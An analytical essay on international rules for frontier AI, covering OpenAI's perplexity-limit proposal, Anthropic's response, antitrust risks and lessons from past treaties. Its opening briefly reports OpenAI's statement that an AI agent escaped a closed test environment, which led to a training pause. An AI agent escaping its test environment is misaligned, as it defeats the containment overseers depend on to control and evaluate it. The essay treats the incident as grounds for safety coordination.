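Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

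The proposal leaves open where to set the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it and what would happen if a company broke it. Altman and Brockman were more specific about checking in 2023, when they and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect the most advanced AI projects.

OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure of progress towards a limit. Its current chief scientist had proposed the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. It would have had the same perplexity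 if it had split its probability evenly between four tokens each time. A better model might have given the three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute threshold is that more efficient training methods would not loosen it in the same way, because perplexity measures the result of training.

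### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also cautions that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game a limit based on it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

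The first and third drawbacks have the same cause. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach the model to solve science problems or write code. A company that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and put its money into reinforcement learning, which would make its model more capable without changing its official loss score.

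OpenAI's own figures show how large this gap can be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit adopted now would constrain companies more, but they could again improve their models by other methods.

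Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each compress the same sentence to 12 bits. One divides it into six tokens, which gives 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 2², or 4. The other divides it into four tokens, which gives 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 2³, or 8. The second score is twice as high, although both models predict the sentence equally well. Counting bits per character would solve this problem. But companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data, so an outside body would probably have to hold the text and run the test.

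### Laws, voluntary limits and treaties

OpenAI has asked for three kinds of rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements for the few companies developing the most capable systems, including independent assessments and incident reports. Lehane also wants those companies to begin setting voluntary standards immediately, and calls for "compatible" international standards, including on when development should slow or stop. Each country could adopt such standards separately, so this is not a request for a treaty. Altman's September appeal to the UN Security Council for shared standards also leaves open whether OpenAI wants one.

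Anthropic's position is similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to slow down together and recently proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement and a rule giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to admit evaluators from several organisations voluntarily. They would check, among other things, how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. Treaty inspectors would need much of the same information, so the trial could show whether such access works without exposing trade secrets.

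In September, Pachocki said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that help their competitors, so their interest in coordination is probably more than public relations. But a company can abandon a voluntary limit whenever its managers decide a rival is getting too close.

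### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree to hold back their products may break it. But a company can legally decide on its own to slow down, even if others do the same. The subscribers must therefore prove an agreement, and public calls for a slowdown are weak evidence of one.

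Under OpenAI's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the common limits individually. That form may matter, because it is legally safer than a mutual promise but gives each company less assurance that its rivals will hold back.

AI companies that agree on shared limits may violate antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and claimed the ban protected public safety. The court held that Congress had already chosen competition and the engineers could not overrule it. AI companies could reply that a shared safety test restricts competition much less than a ban on bidding, and courts allow many industry standards. An agreement to stop training above a certain level would be harder to defend.

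A limit passed by Congress, alone or to carry out a treaty, would change the antitrust question. A company that obeyed it would be following the law, not an agreement with its rivals. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not prohibit joint appeals to government.

The White House accord and the Manchester Compact would not clearly offer this protection, because neither requires companies to do anything. Government encouragement has not been enough before. In the early 1970s, the US State Department arranged for Japanese and European steelmakers to limit their exports to the United States. A consumer group sued, and in 1974 Congress passed a law to protect the steelmakers.

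Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would let companies agree on limits but would not require them to keep to those limits. It could also help the largest companies write rules that shut out smaller competitors.

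### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions, offer some evidence of how far the same governments will go. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks require consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

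The United States was therefore willing to negotiate with its main rivals about AI, but not to accept a binding result. Meanwhile, its armed forces are preparing to use more of these weapons. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that a new command for drones should begin operating by October 2027.

Governments may resist rules on weapons more strongly than rules on commercial AI, because weapons are directly tied to their defence. But frontier models also have military uses. The Council of Europe convention and the UN's AI bodies avoid this problem by excluding defence. A cap on training could not easily exclude it, because armed forces could train a forbidden model and later give it to companies, or use it to gain the advantage the treaty was meant to prevent.

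### Calls for red lines and lobbying against rules

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce the agreement. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline, since Burnham hopes to reach even a political agreement no sooner than 2027. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

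Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. Constantin traces the Altman-Brockman proposal to earlier appeals, including one in July 2026 by 1,134 staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In September Coxon, a departing AI researcher, accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the former British minister Darren Jones then called for a multinational treaty in a letter to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD. Burnham's compact does much less than Jones asked for.

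Other parts of the industry have spent heavily to oppose regulation. Leading the Future, a US political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, has campaigned against state AI laws and for a single, lighter national framework. Its early backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who now wants shared limits on superintelligence. Opposing a patchwork of state laws is consistent with favouring international limits, but the fund's campaigns also make it riskier for politicians to support strict rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports regulation.

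OpenAI's official position has changed since then. In September 2026 Lehane endorsed four California AI bills, and wrote that the company was supporting some it had not endorsed before because models had recently become much more capable. Companies have not yet had to take a position on a treaty text that would limit what they can train, so it is unclear how many would support one.

### Who would gain and who could block

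Common rules would help a company that wants to slow down but fears losing customers to a rival. They would also help governments with little AI industry of their own, which face the risks of frontier models without much say over how companies build them. The countries with the most power to block a treaty have more mixed interests:

| Actor | Possible gain from binding limits | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
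| United States | Assurance that Chinese developers face the same limits | Could leave most of the leading companies outside the treaty |
| China | A limit on how far American companies can pull ahead | Could refuse inspections and keep building larger models |
| EU | Foreign competitors face duties closer to those in its own law | Little power over training elsewhere, apart from Dutch controls on chip-making machines |
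| Leading AI companies | Less risk of losing business by being cautious | Lobbying, and control over information that inspectors need |
| Companies behind the frontier | Less risk that the leaders move further ahead | Lobbying, or moving to a country outside the treaty |

Chinese developers are some months behind the American leaders. A limit just above today's best models would let the Chinese developers catch up, while an immediate freeze on all training would preserve the American lead. The United States therefore has a reason to prefer the freeze, and China has a reason to prefer the higher limit.

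A treaty that tracked chips would need Taiwan's cooperation because TSMC has factories there. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and China opposes its joining treaties as a state. Governments would need a special arrangement to monitor the factories, and China would have to accept its wording.

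## Which explanations of success and deadlock survive comparison

Each negotiation's history can plausibly explain its outcome, but the same explanation may not fit the other negotiations. American support might explain why the bribery convention succeeded, for example, but the tobacco convention passed despite American resistance. The table compares the five main negotiations on eight factors that might account for their results.

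| | UN Code of Conduct | Human rights treaty | Bribery convention | Tobacco convention | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Abandoned in 1992 | No agreed text | In force since 1999 | In force since 2005 | Adopted in 2024, not in force |
| **Sponsor with market power** | No | No | United States | No | EU, in part |
| **Earlier national law** | Voluntary OECD guidelines | French, German and EU laws, the last since weakened | US law of 1977 | Advertising bans in some countries | EU AI Act, then nearly complete |
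| **Business** | Some advisers backed a voluntary code | Main employers' bodies opposed | Divided | Cigarette companies opposed | No clear common position |
| **Forum** | UN, all blocs | Open to all UN members | 34 states | Nearly all states | 57 states and the EU |
| **Subject** | Most corporate conduct, plus host states' duties | All human rights abuse by companies | One offence | One type of product | Nearly all civilian AI |
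| **Agreement on the harm** | Little | On abuses, but not on liability | Grew before 1997 | Strong | General |
| **Visible compliance** | In part | Laws, but not all abuses | Laws, but rarely bribes | Mostly | Laws, but rarely private systems |
| **Cost of staying outside** | Low | Low | Low, and outsiders could win contracts | Low | Low |

### Testing the factors

A sponsor with market power helped the bribery convention succeed, but the tobacco convention succeeded without one, through WHO's leadership and the support of a large group of poorer countries. Market power was also not always enough, since the EU has one of the world's largest markets and still gave way on how the AI convention treats private companies.

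An earlier national law can create pressure for a treaty. The United States punished foreign bribery alone for more than two decades, according to Stephan's *Regulatory Competition and Anticorruption Law*, and this led American companies to press for a treaty. They had tried to get the American law weakened in the 1980s and failed. European due diligence laws could have created similar pressure for the human rights treaty, but the EU weakened its law before it began to apply. An earlier law therefore seems to help only if companies cannot easily get rid of it.

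The tobacco convention also shows that a treaty can be adopted even when the whole industry it regulates opposes it. Cigarette companies had few allies, partly because they could not persuade other industries to fear similar regulation. The human rights treaty would cover nearly every industry, so its opponents already have allies across business. Business opposition probably matters more when a treaty covers many industries.

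A small forum is not essential either, because nearly every country took part in the tobacco talks. It is also not enough, because the Council of Europe's forum was fairly small and willing, yet its treaty largely let each country decide how to deal with private companies.

The idea that treaties on narrow subjects are more likely to succeed fits the five cases well. Of the two treaties with the firmest duties, one covers a single offence and the other a single type of product, while both broad UN projects stalled. But the UN agreement on illicit payments was also narrow, and governments abandoned it in 1979. The AI convention shows that governments can adopt a broad treaty if its duties are general enough.

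Agreement on the harm has a similar weakness as an explanation. Governments came to agree more about the harm of bribery between the failures of the 1970s and the 1997 convention, and they agreed strongly about the harm of tobacco. But hardly any government defends forced labour or poisoned wells, yet the human rights talks have stalled because governments disagree about who should pay and which court should decide.

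Governments agreed to ban foreign bribery even though bribes are hard to see, so agreement cannot require visible compliance. Governments lost little by staying outside a treaty in all five cases, so that cannot explain why the results differed.

Two factors together fit the results better than any single one: whether the treaty could work without its opponents, and whether the states it needed expected to gain from shared restraint. Most tobacco measures worked without the United States. The bribery convention needed Germany and Japan, which came to accept a ban that also bound their rivals. The human rights treaty needs home states, which would expose their own companies to claims and gain little in return. In the AI talks, European governments thought they needed the United States and weakened the text to keep it involved. The UN Code needed both home and host states, and by the late 1980s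 each side had less need for a bargain with the other.

This explanation benefits from hindsight, because it is easier to say which states a treaty needed once the result is known. Two environmental negotiations provide a partial check on it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) traces the treaty's origins to a disagreement between the United States and the European Community. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and when international talks began in 1981 it proposed controls on CFC use, starting with aerosols. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. By March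 1985 governments had agreed only on a framework convention that set no limits.

Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American industries argued that they had no acceptable alternative to CFCs. But in October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. Eleven months later governments agreed to halve production and consumption of the five main CFCs by 1998. They later tightened the target to a near-complete phase-out, by the end of 1995 for rich countries and by 2010 for poorer ones.

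The protocol also put countries that stayed outside it at a trading disadvantage. SPREP's *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) identifies two common kinds of treaty rules on non-parties. Some oblige parties to encourage others to join, while others restrict trade with outsiders unless they meet the treaty's standards. According to Brack, the protocol's parties were to list products containing CFCs and then ban imports of them from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that it met the protocol's limits.

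From 1993 the rules also put pressure on exporters. Suppose a party made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 30 to a non-party. Before 1993 it would have counted 70 tonnes as its own consumption, but now it had to count all 100. It could stay within its limit by cutting use at home, or by persuading its customer to join.

According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Some mainly wanted more countries to join, while others wanted to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The restrictions could do both by making it less profitable to stay out. The protocol had 163 parties by 1997, and the WTO records that every country had joined by 2009. But poorer countries also received extra time and money to replace CFCs, so the membership figures don't isolate the effect of the trade restrictions.

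The Montreal Protocol supports the explanation that treaties succeed when companies gain from shared restraint. DuPont could sell substitutes to the same customers, and the trade rules protected companies in member countries from competitors outside the treaty. The protocol is also another case of a narrow treaty with a powerful sponsor that had already acted at home. But it counts against the idea that treaties succeed only in small forums.

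Similar trade rules would have helped the bribery convention less. A company from a country outside the convention that bribes a minister wins a contract in the minister's country, so the parties cannot take that contract away by closing their own markets.

### The plastics talks

The plastics negotiators had a clearer mandate than those working on human rights. In March 2022, 175 states voted to negotiate a legally binding instrument, according to *Insights from international environmental legislation and protocols for the global plastic treaty*. The talks failed for the second time in August 2025, in Geneva. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that twelve days of negotiation had not advanced the text.

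Besides the optional wording on production limits, the latest paper by the committee's chair, Julio Cordano, includes an option to phase out products containing chemicals of concern. The plastics industry opposes it, KSL reports. Delegates were due to discuss the paper in December 2026, before formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano told CNA in October that a deal was possible at the Nairobi talks.

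Governments agree that plastic pollution is harmful, but not on whether to limit production. Plastics are made mostly from oil and gas, so oil exporters have little to gain from a shared limit. There has been no equivalent of DuPont's announcement, because replacing plastic with paper or reusable containers would give oil companies no new product to sell. The talks have stalled even though plastic production is much easier to measure than bribery.

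The roughly 100 countries that want the plastics treaty to address production could write their own treaty without the opponents, and rules on the products sold in their own markets might work well. Limiting global production would be harder, because producers outside the treaty could expand and sell elsewhere. The plastics talks therefore fit the explanation so far. If Saudi Arabia and the United States accepted binding production limits in Nairobi without a large concession in return, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

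Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater give a different explanation in a Nature commentary, according to the Utrecht account. They see the plastics talks as part of an "institutional paralysis" in which environmental bodies meet often but achieve little. Better procedures might help, but they would not give an oil exporter a reason to accept a limit.

### What 224 studies found

A handful of cases cannot show whether a factor matters in general, but Steven Hoffman's 2022 review of treaties, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, offers broader evidence. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of those studies reported enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Nautilus'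 interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, *Do International Treaties Work?* The analysis covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured different outcomes, from trade to child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted the results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If a treaty seems to reduce child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, the Z-statistic is 2. The researchers had set out many of their comparisons in advance in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have chosen them to fit the results.

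In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. On average, they found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these five fields, enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body was the only design feature linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

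Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, as did those from economic organisations such as the OECD and WTO. But these organisations mostly deal with trade and finance, so it is hard to tell whether the forum or the subject explains the better results.

The review supports the use of penalties, but there are several reasons not to treat it as a verdict on all treaties:

- **The sample is small.** The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers may choose to study the ones with good data or a high profile.
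- **A missing effect can mean missing evidence.** As with tobacco, there may be too few outsiders for a good comparison.
- **Z-statistics mix size with precision.** Four times as much data would roughly halve the standard error and double the Z-statistic, even if the treaty had no greater effect.
- **Governments choose which penalties to accept.** They may agree to enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the penalties would get credit for the governments' intentions.

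A treaty can also have benefits that such studies overlook. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that the tobacco convention was crucial to Uruguay's defence of its health warnings against Philip Morris. It also acknowledges that treaty talks are expensive and can fail, and that any benefits take years to appear. Poirier and Hoffman go further and argue that, outside trade and finance, most future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

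The bribery convention seems to contradict their finding on oversight, since bribery by member states' firms fell after peer reviews became stricter. But the convention was negotiated at the OECD to equalise competition for exports, so it resembles the trade treaties that did well without formal penalties. The reviews also pressed governments to use their own penalties.

### When high compliance means little

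Researchers were already debating enforcement in the early 1990s, when Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others observed that states usually comply with treaties even though they rarely face penalties. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and recommended assistance and discussion over punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may show only that a treaty requires little. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras that rehearse little play no more wrong notes at concerts than others. But those orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and tend to avoid ones they expect to break.

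Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. If a country was going to cut pollution by 9 per cent anyway, a treaty requiring 10 per cent has little depth, and full compliance with it achieves little.

A model of two trading states shows why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. Without a treaty, each state would charge tariffs of 100 per cent. If one breaks an agreed limit, the other withdraws its concessions for a set number of periods. In this example, two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. Larger cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperation. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

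Their evidence includes rules against oil pollution from ships. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost an operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The penalty probably mattered, but so did the change in what inspectors had to check, since a tank is much easier to find than a discharge in the open ocean.

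Downs and colleagues regard the Montreal Protocol as shallow. They cite research suggesting that it mainly recorded cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This is a fair criticism of the original target, but companies may have been cutting because they expected the treaty. DuPont had made its forecast conditional on incentives, which a limit on CFCs could provide. The later phase-out also required much more than the original text.

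Their argument is a useful warning about the AI convention. Parties can meet many of its duties with laws they already have, so the first reports may well show good compliance even if the convention has not changed how anyone uses AI.

### Demanding terms and wide membership

If more demanding treaties need penalties that many states dislike, governments may have to choose between strong duties and many members. Downs and colleagues suggest this could explain why many demanding treaties have few members, but they leave open whether the trade-off is real.

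*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, by Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, uses more than 200 global environmental treaties to test whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members. Treaties with more specific duties had fewer ratifications. Monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference, while financial or technical assistance and procedures for settling disputes were associated with more members. The paper concludes that governments don't always need to weaken a treaty to get others to join.

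That conclusion is more secure for existing treaties than for ongoing talks. Bernauer and colleagues studied texts that negotiators had agreed on, and acknowledge that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. A state that would reject strict inspections may block them before a treaty is ready to ratify, just as opponents of a production limit are trying to keep it out of the plastics treaty.

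The trade-off may also depend on whether every member has the same duties. Bernauer and colleagues cite a model by Gilligan in which it disappears if states can accept different levels of obligation. The Montreal Protocol fits this idea, since it gave poorer countries longer deadlines and gained members while its limits became stricter. The AI convention also lets states choose different obligations for companies, but it sets no minimum standard and no date by which states with weaker obligations must catch up. This kind of flexibility can bring in members without making the treaty stronger over time.

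### How much the cases can prove

This comparison has only seven cases, including Montreal and plastics, but eight factors that are each either present or absent could combine in 256 ways. Many explanations will fit so few cases. The cases are also well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously, and the comparison leaves out treaties that no government thought worth proposing.

The cases are also not independent. WHO borrowed the framework convention model from environmental treaties, and the investment treaties that helped end the Code talks also changed what governments could bargain over later. Success also has several meanings. The tobacco convention has far more members than the bribery convention, but the evidence that it changed behaviour is weaker.

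Evidence from inside a negotiation is therefore more persuasive than the pattern in the table. Germany, for example, accepted the tobacco convention only after negotiators added the exception for constitutional limits. This shows how a factor worked in one case, though not how often it would work elsewhere.

### What carries over to AI

Whether an AI treaty can work without its opponents depends on the treaty's purpose. Willing governments could set common tests for AI products sold in their own markets, but they could not cap the world's most powerful models if the United States or China stayed out.

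Trade restrictions could in some ways be stronger for AI than they were for CFCs, because advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers, whereas CFCs were cheap to make. If those suppliers' governments joined a treaty, outsiders could find it hard to train large models. But a large country shut out of the market would have a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions would weaken as it succeeded.

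The oil tanker case supports rules that inspectors can check on physical equipment. Inspectors could check large groups of chips much as they check ballast tanks, at least while frontier training needs them. A model's abilities are harder to check, more like oil discharged at sea.

**Technical change.** The Montreal Protocol let its parties tighten existing limits as new evidence emerged. Once they agreed on a change, it bound all of them after six months, without another round of ratifications. They agreed on these changes at meetings two or three years apart. Over that time, a fixed compute limit would allow considerably more capable models as algorithms improved, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to use a similar procedure much more often.

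The explanation based on substitutes applies poorly to AI. Refrigerator makers could switch to another coolant and sell much the same product. An AI company under a training limit could improve its existing models or build specialised ones, but if customers want more general ability, it may have nothing equivalent to offer. Divisions within industry helped the bribery convention, but this explanation also applies only partly to AI. General Electric was already subject to a criminal law that didn't apply to its foreign rivals, while AI companies that favour a slowdown can still change their minds.

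There is less agreement about the harm from AI than there was about ozone depletion after 1985, when scientists could measure the damage. A serious accident might bring governments closer together, as the ozone hole did, but it would be unsafe to wait for one before agreeing on a treaty meant to prevent the worst accidents.

**Military value.** None of the five main treaties had to limit something that armed forces might consider decisive, but the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did. MIRI's researchers cite it as a precedent for AI. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding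 to those it found.

Later arms treaties show that military value does not rule out deep cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate their shorter- and intermediate-range missiles, and START I later cut their strategic weapons substantially. Neither treaty relied on formal penalties. Downs and colleagues hesitate to call these treaties deep, because the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have cut its forces anyway. In AI, the two leading powers are still expanding the capacity that a treaty would limit, so the naval case is the closer parallel.
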